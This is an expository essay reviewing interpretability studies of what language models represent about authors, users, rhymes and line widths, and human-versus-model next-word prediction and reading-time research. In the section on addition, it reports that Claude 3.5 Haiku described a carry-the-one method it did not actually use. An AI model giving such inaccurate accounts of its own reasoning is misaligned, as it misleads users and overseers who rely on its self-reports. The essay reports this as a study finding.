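In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas used a made-up encyclopedia to test whether a language model represents the author of a text. The encyclopedia has three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors hold one set of beliefs, B-type authors hold another, and O-type authors hold both sets, including beliefs that contradict each other. Each article lists ten beliefs picked at random from those of a single author. Andreas trained a small network of an older design on 10,000 of these articles, which were not labeled by author.

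The network learned that most individual authors don't contradict themselves, even though the encyclopedia as a whole does. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal state after the fifth token of an article. The classifier identified the author's type in 98% of new articles.

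That is close to the best possible accuracy. If each token is one statement, and the two sets of beliefs are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author will by chance pick all five statements from the same set one time in sixteen. An ideal reader guesses wrong only in that case. Since a third of the authors are O-type, the highest possible accuracy is 1 − 1/48, or 97.9%.

But a program that counted the statements from each set would score just as well, so the 98% shows that the information is in the network, not that the network uses it. Andreas therefore also set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles. The network then produced A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type statements otherwise, though nobody had trained it to take instructions in this form.

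Andreas claimed that real language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write. The evidence came from other people's experiments. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found a single unit whose activity showed whether a review was favourable. The unit's activity matched the ratings of film reviews 92% of the time, and forcing it up or down made the network write praise or complaints. In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues worked with stories and laboratory instructions. When they edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out.

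In another experiment, which examined only outputs, Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fewer than 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts about the questions. Andreas interprets them as changing which author the model was imitating.

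In this picture, a model has no beliefs of its own about a disputed matter, since the people who wrote its training text disagreed. The author it imitates takes shape as it samples text, rather than being chosen in advance. If it happens to sample a sentence about the evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a good model has to continue as someone who believes they are. Andreas cautioned that the experiments had found narrow slices of beliefs and goals, useful for particular tasks, and that models at the time were often incoherent.

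### What the text leaves out

Bob writes "colour" one time in ten. When he does, the predictor still gives "fortnight" a probability of 0.74, although Bob uses the word only 20% of the time. Its average loss on his next choice is 1.64 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gave both options even odds. Yet the predictor has made no mistake, because Ann wrote nine in ten of the texts that contain "colour", and its probabilities are exactly right over all those texts. They are wrong for Bob, but nothing in the text so far shows that he wrote it.

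In May 2026 Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, turned this into a general limit on predicting from text. What people write depends on their goals, their beliefs, the facts in front of them and the institutions they work in, as well as on the words so far. Call all of this *Z*. The text is sufficient for predicting the next token if learning *Z* would not change the prediction, which in the notation of information theory is

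I(*next*; *Z* | *text*) = 0.

Where the condition fails, even a predictor with unlimited capacity and perfect training can only average over the circumstances that fit the text.

Corielli's example is a source of zeros and ones with two settings. In one setting the digits strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin toss. Suppose the coin is in use but the last few digits happen to have alternated, so the ideal predictor gives the alternating setting a probability of 0.9. It then gives the next alternation a probability of 0.95, which implies an expected loss of about 0.29 bits on the next digit. Its actual average loss will be 2.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who knew the coin was in use. Corielli calls the missing information a "sufficiency gap".

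Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't close the gap, because it makes the predictor less confident everywhere, including where the digits really do alternate. Evidence from outside the text helps, such as a retrieved document or a person who can check. Suppose a signal of known reliability indicates that the coin is in use. By Bayes' rule, the predictor switches to favoring the coin only if the signal's reliability is greater than the probability it had put on the wrong setting. If the signal is right 80% of the time, that probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.69, but if it is right 95% of the time, the probability falls to 0.32. The predictor must also have learned what such signals mean.

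Corielli proves that the gap can exist but doesn't measure it in real writing, where a few pages may reveal a great deal about their author. The gap also doesn't mean that prediction can teach only human-level abilities, because a human reader with the same pages lacks the same information. It matters most for predicting a particular person. An ideal predictor may have exactly the right degree of uncertainty about the author of an anonymous paragraph and still make bad mistakes about that author that an old friend would not.

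### Traits a model ascribes to its user

Andreas's two methods, the classifier and the tampering, are still the main ways to study what models represent about people. Researchers record the activity inside a model as it reads many texts, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as the writer's age, from the recordings. A successful probe shows that the information can be read out. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the output changes too.

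A probe's score is easy to overrate. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor (how well simple features of the input predict the property) and a ceiling (the best anyone could do with the whole input). With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, a probe that scores 0.6 has covered five-sixths of the distance between them. The same score shows much less if the floor is 0.55. Garg reexamined four well-known probing studies, which had reported, respectively, that models represent where places are, track the position in a game of Othello, separate true statements from false ones, and register their users' demographic traits. Some of these claims hold up against a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text itself largely explains others.

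Even where the text alone explains a probe's high score, the model may still represent the property. When the wording alone is enough to score close to the maximum, a probe can't show whether the model has inferred anything beyond it.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extracting a model's beliefs about a user and inserting them into another copy of the model. A "belief" is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers to a multiple-choice question about the user, such as the user's gender or level of education. One copy of the model reads the conversation, and the second receives only the question and a list of 128 numbers extracted from the first. Training adjusts how the method extracts and inserts these numbers until the second copy answers as the model would after reading the conversation.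 The team used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 58,000 conversations and prompts, and asked about thirteen user attributes.

The team then edited the 128 numbers, for instance by moving them from the average for users the model inferred to be men towards the average for users it inferred to be women. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits changed 78% of the answers about the targeted attribute. Edits of the same size to the model's full internal state, made in the usual way, changed 21%, and random edits changed 13%. Editing the 128 numbers could also change ordinary writing, such as a story's protagonist or a film recommendation.

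They were not very precise, though, and on average also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve attributes. The other two models gave weaker results, and in Qwen3-8B random edits changed 27% of answers. The method also trains its insertion step to change these very answers, so the 78% shows that a belief inserted at that location takes effect. It is less clear how often the model uses that location when nothing is inserted.

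Holmov and colleagues measured how a model represents its user, not whether that representation is accurate. They also showed that earlier work may have measured something else. A common shortcut is to train a probe on prompts with an inserted statement of the user's trait. For Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on other prompts with such statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model has to infer the trait from hints. Probes trained with Holmov and colleagues' new method scored about 0.7 on both.

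*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) offers another way to reveal such hints. In one example, a user mentions that they like lifting heavy weights and asks for the fact box that would head their Wikipedia biography. The model has to fill in a gender, and it writes "Male". Researchers can then trace which of its neurons led to that word. One of these neurons responds merely to the word "gender" in the template, so a neuron can help produce the answer without representing anything about the user.

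### Plans for a rhyme

A predictor can't see a writer's plans any more than the writer's name, so the same sum applies to them. After "Someone who handles financial records is", if the next noun is *accountant* with probability 0.7, *auditor* with 0.2 and *bookkeeper* with 0.1, then the next word should be *an* with probability 0.9 and *a* with 0.1. To get these probabilities right, a predictor has to take some account of the noun that follows the article.

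Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences where the choice between *a* and *an* depends on the next word. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose *a*. Only the largest, with 14 billion, reliably produced *an* where it was correct. Hanna and Ameisen found features (patterns of activity that usually stand for one recognisable concept) for words such as *accountant* that were already active before the article. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing *an*, and raising the features to five times their usual strength made the models much better at it.

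Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word later, which they call forward planning, and to choose words in between that lead up to it, which they call backward planning. Finding the future word with a probe isn't enough, because even a program that plans nothing can have future output that is perfectly readable, such as one that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

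A language model can represent a word it may use to end a line before it starts writing that line. In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed both and added a feature for *green*, the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. Suppressing *rabbit* also changed the words in the middle of the line to suit *habit*. When the team added features for chosen words in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

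The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans. They also chose their case studies from their successes, and estimated that their method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Other models plan less. Given nearly a thousand first lines, the Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters found a rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its features for one rhyme with those for another, it switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. The model seems to start its second line without much of a plan. As it nears the end of that line, it uses the end of the first line to determine the rhyme.

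*What's the plan?* (2026) and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) both find that planning depends on model size, but the first tests it with interventions and the second with probes. In *What's the plan?*, intervening at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model tested, but intervening at the line break worked only in some, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The study also found more signs of planning after post-training. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes trained on a thousand synthetic couplets could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, and the advantage of decoding it there grew with model size in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, the probe result alone only suggests planning.

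In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tried the rabbit experiment on four small open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In 703 of 720 samples, adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the new line and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Jacopin then replaced all the model's representations at the line break, at every layer, with those from a poem that called for a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Interventions changed the rhyme only when made immediately before the rhyme word. Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation of the Claude 3.5 Haiku result, because that model is far larger.

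Together these studies are fair evidence that some models plan a rhyme, that small models hardly do, and that the plan's location varies between models. None of the studies covers the largest models of 2026.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why prediction might teach planning slowly. If a model in training fails to predict *an*, it incurs a small loss on that token, but the text then supplies *an*, which makes *accountant* easy to predict. The model never has to continue from its own wrong word. Training in which a model continues from its own words and is rewarded for the outcome might therefore encourage planning more strongly than prediction does. Post-training often includes such rewards, which may be why *What's the plan?* found more planning in models after post-training.

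### Stories about false beliefs

Predicting a story often requires tracking what its characters believe. Andreas gave a 2022 version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and added that Pat was wrong.

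Psychologists test the same ability in young children. In one standard story, a bag holds popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. The child has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag. In 2024, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported testing language models on 40 tasks of this type. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly on a false-belief story, three matched stories in which the character is not deceived, and reversed versions of all four. Older models passed none, GPT-3.5 passed 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%. Kosinski put GPT-4's score at about the level of six-year-old children in earlier studies.

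Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, had objected to an earlier version of Kosinski's results in 2023. He made small changes to the stories that would not confuse a person. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn, and in another Sam can't read. GPT-3.5, which had done well on the original stories, still answered that Sam expected chocolate. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. A model that has only learned to go from "the bag is labeled chocolate" to "she thinks it is chocolate" will pass the standard story, so altered stories are needed to detect the shortcut.

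Kosinski's control stories partly answered this, since a model that always assumes the character is deceived will fail them. Defenders of the models could add that the transparent bag story tests more than the ability to represent beliefs. A reader also has to notice that the bag's transparency matters and that someone who can see the contents doesn't need the label. A model may be weak at that and still represent beliefs. But a person who understands how seeing affects belief can follow the story without having read about a transparent bag before.

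In a broader comparison, also from 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave several tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 1,907 people. GPT-4 equalled or beat the people at understanding false beliefs, hints and irony, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, instead of simply whether the speaker knew, GPT-4 did almost perfectly. It could evidently draw the inference but had avoided committing to it, perhaps because of its post-training, so tests can also understate a model's ability.

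These models are several generations old, so their failures don't show that current models would fail too. But a better score on the same stories would prove little, because both the standard and altered versions have been on the internet for years and a model may have learned the answers along with them. A fair test needs new alterations each time. Even a fair test measures only behaviour, so to learn whether a model tracks Sam's belief or uses a shortcut, an experimenter would have to find the representation of that belief and change it, as Li and colleagues did with the beaker.

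### Counting characters, and what prediction leaves inside

Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next line break, a model has to infer that width from earlier lines, where each break shows that the next word wouldn't have fitted. It also has to count the characters in the current line, although it receives only a sequence of tokens.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and found that by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability. The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A simple probe can read the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, even though the model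 doesn't keep it as a single quantity that rises steadily. Other parts of the model rotate this curve against a similar one for the line width, so that the two line up when the line is nearly full. The model then compares the space left with the length of the word it is about to write.

The interventions fit this account. Deleting the dimensions that hold the count seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one example, the model had reached the word "called" after 42 characters, and the next word was *aluminum*. Replacing the count with other values changed whether the model predicted a line break.

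Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses this study to argue that people who call language models "just next-token predictors" confuse the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Like Kulveit, he holds that human brains also learn by predicting sensory input, but people doing a sum don't feel that they are predicting anything. In the same way, training Claude to predict line breaks produced a mechanism that counts and compares, rather than a table of how often a line break follows each token.

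On that point the evidence supports him. The intermediate steps are about characters and widths, and nobody could have deduced them from the training objective. But the last stage of the mechanism consists of features that Gurnee and colleagues label "predict newline", and it draws on features for the next word, so the study doesn't show that prediction is absent inside the model. The comparison with people is looser here because, although a brain may learn by prediction, a person speaking doesn't output probabilities for their next word the way a language model does.

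Alexander also holds that at the level between training and mechanism, people and AIs both do "good, normal thinking", such as carrying the one in a sum. A case study by Lindsey and colleagues tests this almost directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two methods at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other looked up the final digit that 6 and 9 give, which is 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

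People also memorise sums of single digits, so the model's method is not entirely different from theirs. But the model described a different method from the one it used. It had learned to explain addition from the many explanations people have written, while different pressures had shaped how it learned to add, so its account of its own reasoning was a good prediction of what a person would say.

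## People and language models compared at guessing the next word

People can do the task that language models are trained on. A person reads the start of a text, guesses what comes next, sees the answer and guesses again, and researchers can compare the person's score with a model's. Reading experiments offer a less direct comparison, by testing whether people read more slowly at words to which a model gave a low probability.

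### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, described the first of these games in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He wanted to measure the entropy of English, but his tables of letter frequencies covered runs of only three letters. They gave a figure of about 3.1 bits per letter, which didn't account for grammar or meaning. English speakers know much more than that about which letters are likely, so Shannon used people's guesses to estimate the entropy.

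A player saw the text so far and kept guessing the next letter or space until they got it right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the player needed one guess for 79 of them, two for 8, and more than five for only 8.

Shannon then replaced each symbol with the number of guesses the player needed. The resulting numbers, mostly 1s, contain as much information as the text, because an identical twin of the player would make the same guesses in the same order and could use the numbers to recover the text. The numbers are also easier to work with, since counting how often each one occurs is enough to put limits on the entropy.

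Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. Perhaps every letter is equally uncertain, with odds of 80 to 20 each time, which makes the entropy 0.72 bits per letter. Or perhaps 60% of the letters are certain and the other 40% are toss-ups between two candidates. The first guess would still be right 80% of the time (all of the 60% and half of the 40%), but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits. The record of guesses can't tell us which is true, so it gives a range. With *q*ᵢ for the share of letters that took *i* guesses, the general rule is

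Σ *i* (*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ₊₁) log₂ *i* ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ.

When the player could see the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and Shannon's bounds on the entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. For someone who knew only how common each letter is, the uncertainty would be about 4 bits per letter. The lower bound holds only for a player who always guesses in the best possible order, but Shannon believed it was loose enough for other reasons to more than make up for human mistakes. The samples were small and came from a single biography of Thomas Jefferson.

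Later estimates were similar. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter and got about 1.3 bits, and a text-compression program reached about 1.5 bits in 1996. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) mentions a criticism of the betting method, that people tend to overestimate the chances of very unlikely events. The same criticism may also apply to Shannon's method.

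Shannon also had a player guess text backwards. This felt much harder, but the player's first guess was right 66 times, compared with 70 times going forwards. Ordinary English, at least letter by letter, therefore seems almost as easy to predict backwards as forwards, unlike the list of products and primes, which is much harder to predict in one direction than in the other.

As *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out, Shannon's players only had to give their best guess, while a language model has to estimate probabilities. A player can put the candidates in the right order without knowing whether the first has a 90% or a 40% chance. Comparing people with models therefore requires either scoring the models on their top guess alone or finding a way to get probabilities from people.

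### A contest on web pages

A popular estimate that people have a perplexity of about 12 was extrapolated from their ratings of sentences, not measured by having them guess the next word. In a 2017 study, people rated how human various sentences looked, some of them written by weak language models. The researchers fitted a curve relating the models' ratings to their perplexities, then extended it far beyond the data to find a perplexity for humans. A 2020 presentation by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro compared this figure with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5, which for a while suggested that people were well ahead.

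*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traces this history and then reports a contest with 60 players. They were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. Each player worked through a random passage from a collection of web pages, naming the most likely next token and then seeing the right one.

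The players made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same collection, and GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. In an earlier forum version, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence's *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, GPT-3 scored 49%, also far ahead of the players, but one player who had made only 70 guesses beat the smallest model.

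Some of the gap between people and language models may come from the tokens. Players had to guess tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary but had not studied how it splits up words. The website stopped them from entering impossible tokens, and the analysis left out the 6.3% of cases where the answer was something they couldn't type, such as a line break. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of this was due to easier tokens. The filter also removes many rare names, which a model trained on a vast number of web pages is especially good at predicting.

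The models might also have seen these web pages in training, but that seems to have made little difference. GPT-Neo-125M was right 48.1% of the time on text from its training set and 48.3% on text it had never seen.

A more serious concern is that the players had little practice. Seven of them each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses, and still scored only 26% to 32%. But a commenter on the forum post noted that when we call a Go program superhuman, we are comparing it with the best players from a large population, who have trained for years. By that standard, all of these players were beginners. The contest shows that models beat ordinary educated readers, but not how good people could become. Shlegeris and colleagues thought that some people might beat small models with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

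### Getting probabilities out of people

Counting correct guesses ignores most of a model's output, so the team also tried to estimate human perplexity. People can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, and asking them how likely they think the true token is would give away the answer. But they can compare two candidates, and enough comparisons determine the probability they assign to the true token.

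Take the speaker who answers *yes*, *no* and *maybe* with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose the true answer this time is *no*. Someone who knows the speaker well would say that *yes* was 3.5 times as likely as *no*, and *maybe* half as likely. Adding these ratios to 1, for *no* itself, gives 5, and one divided by 5 is 0.2, the probability of *no*. In general, with *h* for a person's probabilities and *y* for the true token,

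1 / *h*(*y*) = Σ *h*(*x*) / *h*(*y*),

where the sum runs over every token *x* in the vocabulary.

Since 50,000 comparisons per token would be far too many, the team drew about ten alternatives to each true token from the small version of GPT-2, which mostly generates likely ones. To correct for this selection, they divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 had assigned to the alternative. The 54 players saw the start of a web page and two tokens, and rated the chance that a given one was the true token by choosing one of 11 settings from 1% to 99%. They made 1,640 comparisons, covering 120 true tokens.

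People did worse than the small GPT-2 and, according to Buck and colleagues, worse than a toy model with only two layers. This estimate is much less reliable than the count of correct guesses. Using only a few rival tokens tends to make any predictor look better than it is, because the sample usually misses the rare comparisons that would add most to the sum. People can also look worse than they are, because they are bad at giving accurate probabilities even when they have a fair idea of what comes next. A player who is 99% sure of the wrong token contributes a ratio of 99, compared with 1 for an undecided player. Some players also found the scoring system hard to understand.

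Combining comparisons from different players requires assuming that they all have the same probabilities, which the forum post itself calls dubious. In an example from *Learning to vary* (2025), 39 people continued the words "There are now rumblings that". The most common continuation was *are*, with six votes, followed by *can*, *sound* and *shake*, and many words came up only once. One answer per person can't show whether everyone was unsure in the same way or different people had different words in mind. If players do differ, averaging their ratios exaggerates the loss. For example, if one player gives the true token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.1, their average loss is 2.2 bits, but averaging 1/0.5 and 1/0.1 before taking the logarithm gives 2.6.

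The estimate for these players was also higher than Shannon's bounds, which correspond to a perplexity between about 7 and 60 at 4.5 letters per token. Buck and colleagues suggested that their method may have inflated the estimate, that Shannon used different texts, and that his players (his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver) may have been better or more practised. The second experiment supports the first's finding about who predicts better, but its estimate of human perplexity deserves little confidence.

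### Other contests, and why good writers lose

The closest earlier study that Shlegeris and colleagues found was by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues. Its 50 participants correctly guessed the next word of a podcast transcript 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. GPT-2 is much weaker than GPT-3, so a narrower gap is not surprising.

In *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), 13 people read stories and typed what they thought the whole next clause would be, for 31 clauses in all. ChatGPT's first guess was right for eight clauses that all six or seven people who tried them had missed, though it may have memorised some of the stories. The models in all these contests are now old, so today's models presumably have a larger lead over people.

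People who lose to GPT-2 at guessing the next word can still write much better than it does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to each of them. That takes knowledge of many things that don't affect whether a text makes sense, such as which of two synonyms a news site prefers. These contests support Ward A's belief that GPT-2 was already better than humans at predicting most text, but they also show that being better at prediction guarantees little about other abilities.

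### Fitting a model to a reader

Guessing is slow and deliberate, and people may have different expectations when they read normally. Psychologists measure expectations during normal reading through reading times. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each new word, and a computer records how long they spend on each one. In eye tracking, a camera records where the person looks and for how long. People read predictable words faster. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the extra time a word takes is proportional to its surprisal.

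The theory is about the reader's own probabilities, which nobody can observe, so researchers substitute a language model's. They first predict each word's reading time from simple properties such as its length, its position and how common it is. Then they add the model's surprisal:

time = *a* + *b* × length + *c* × frequency + *d* × surprisal + error,

with further terms for position and the like. The model's "fit" is how much this addition improves the predicted reading times, ideally on data that played no part in choosing the numbers *a* to *d*. In one large self-paced study using GPT-2, *d* was about 2 milliseconds per bit. A word with a probability of 1/16 would then take about 6 milliseconds longer than a similar word with a probability of 1/2.

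The older way to measure how predictable a word is is the cloze task, in which people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. If 30 of 100 people write *glasses*, the cloze probability of *glasses* is 0.3. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, compared these human predictions with GPT-2's on six sets of human reading times. GPT-2's predictions fitted four of the six sets better.

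Nair and Oh also found that part of GPT-2's advantage came from finer measurement. A cloze task with forty to ninety people can't distinguish a word with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a million, because most likely nobody will write either. When they drew only as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers, and counted them in the same way, GPT-2 no longer fit reading times better than the cloze task did. The fit also got worse when they pooled words with similar meanings, or stopped GPT-2 from distinguishing between rare words. A language model can therefore fit reading times better than human guesses do, even if its expectations are no closer to a reader's.

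### Better predictors that fit worse

Early studies found that the better a model predicted text, the better it fitted people's reading times. The oldest models, called n-gram models, count how often a word follows the previous one to four words. Neural networks were better at both predicting text and fitting reading times. From about 2022 the trend reversed, and models that predicted text better fitted reading times worse, as Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen recount in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026).

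Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested five models from one family and eight from another. Models with lower perplexity consistently fit human reading times worse. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names, and the fitted equations compensated by overestimating the time spent on words such as modal verbs and conjunctions.

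The old and new results are probably two parts of one curve. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. Most predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and got steadily worse after that. Most of the early models had not yet reached that peak, while later ones had trained on hundreds of times as much text.

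*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) reports that the reversal also appears in models trained on text from which researchers had carefully removed the test passages. This suggests that the reversal is not just a result of large models having seen those passages during training.

### Too much memory

Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory of the training text. They estimate that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models also forget much less of what they read than people do, and can sometimes memorise a passage after seeing it a few times.

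Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has memorised the answer gives *Tupelo* a high probability, but many readers never knew it or have forgotten it, so they slow down. This explains why the large models did so badly on names, and why training on more text eventually makes a model less like a reader. In a study Oh and Linzen cite, training on some biology and physics textbooks helped models match readers who knew those subjects, but training on too many made the match worse.

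The second is short-term memory of the text. A person's memory of earlier words fades, but a modern language model can access its exact representation of any earlier word, even one thousands of words back. If a shopping list at the start of a story included onions, the model can use that when the onions come up many pages later.

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) tested how well 100 people predict repeated passages. They read transcripts of spoken stories one word at a time and were asked to guess the next word at certain points. The researchers warned them that passages would repeat. When a passage repeats, a model gives nearly every word a probability close to 1, but people predict the repeated words much less accurately.

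Oh and Linzen concede that much of this evidence is preliminary and correlational, because ordinary newspaper articles and stories don't vary memory in a controlled way. They want experiments that ask readers which facts they know and then measure how long they take to read sentences containing those facts.

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), James Michaelov and Roger Levy argue instead that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about which words tend to follow one another. In their eye-tracking data, reading times were more closely related to the frequency of a word, alone or together with the word before it, than to counts based on longer sequences. Across three families of language models, the models that fitted reading times best were those whose predictions most resembled counts of two- and three-word sequences. Models learn these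 simple patterns early in training and more complex ones later. In one family, both the resemblance and the fit to reading times peaked at around two billion tokens of training.

Michaelov and Levy's explanation is based on timing. In natural reading, the eye usually spends less than a quarter of a second on a word, and it has to start preparing its next movement before the brain has fully worked out how the last few words fit together. On this account, readers may well make rich predictions, but their eyes often move on too soon for reading times to show them. Both explanations could be true. Oh and Linzen's better accounts for the Elvis Presley example, but Michaelov and Levy's implies that even a model with a perfectly human memory might fit reading times badly if it made full use of the context.

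### Sentences that lead readers astray

A garden-path sentence at first seems to have one structure but turns out to have another. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most readers think the girl is feeding the lamb until they reach *was*, which shows that someone fed lamb to the girl. Starting the sentence with "The girl who was fed the lamb" prevents this misreading.

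In an earlier experiment, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read *was* and the next two words in sentences of the first kind. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was also higher, by about 4 bits. At 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times smaller than the delay measured in people.

Memory may explain this too. A person may keep only one interpretation in mind, while a language model keeps many, including the one that turns out to be right. Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with models that predict grammatical structure as well as words, which let them set the number of interpretations a model kept from 1 to 1,000. Keeping fewer increased the predicted delay, but it was still far shorter than people's actual delay, even when they removed every correct interpretation so that the model, like a misled reader, had only wrong ones. They conclude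 that something else must happen when people reach *was*, such as going back to rebuild the sentence, which takes time that surprisal doesn't measure.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that surprisal can account for most of the delay in reading garden-path sentences if the model is trained further. They trained GPT-2 to make its surprisal match people's reading times on these sentences, then tested it on new ones with different key words. The share of the human delay that the smallest GPT-2 predicted rose from 7–19%, depending on the type of sentence, to 73–83%. The model also fitted reading times for ordinary text better, even though it had become worse at predicting text, with its perplexity on a collection of stories rising from 53 to 80.

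This is the clearest demonstration that the better predictor can be the worse model of a reader, but it doesn't show that people's delays come from prediction. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that for any pattern of reading difficulty, one can construct a language model whose surprisal reproduces it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence unless there was an independent reason to choose that model. Researchers used to have such a reason because they assumed that the best predictor of text was the right model, but the reversal refuted that assumption.

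The method has limits in practice. When Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 on sentences such as "The reporter that the senator attacked", which most psychologists think are hard because of their demands on memory, even the best result accounted for only 22% of the delay in reading. In August, Timkey (2026) reported a similar limit in eye movements recorded from hundreds of people. Models' next-word probabilities explained the early stages of reading a word, but not the difficulty of fitting it into the sentence, which leads people to look back and reread.

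### Completing sentences instead of reading them

Larger models resemble people more closely in some tasks. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) took 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human completions, and compared the completions with the predictions of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models generally ranked the human answers more accurately.

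One of the sentences was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People most often wrote *hive*, *swarm*, *bee*, *nest* and *wasp*. The top five predictions of a model with 160 million parameters included *new* and *pest*. The largest model's top five were *swarm*, *bee*, *colony* and two word fragments that are probably the beginnings of *hive* and *wasp*.

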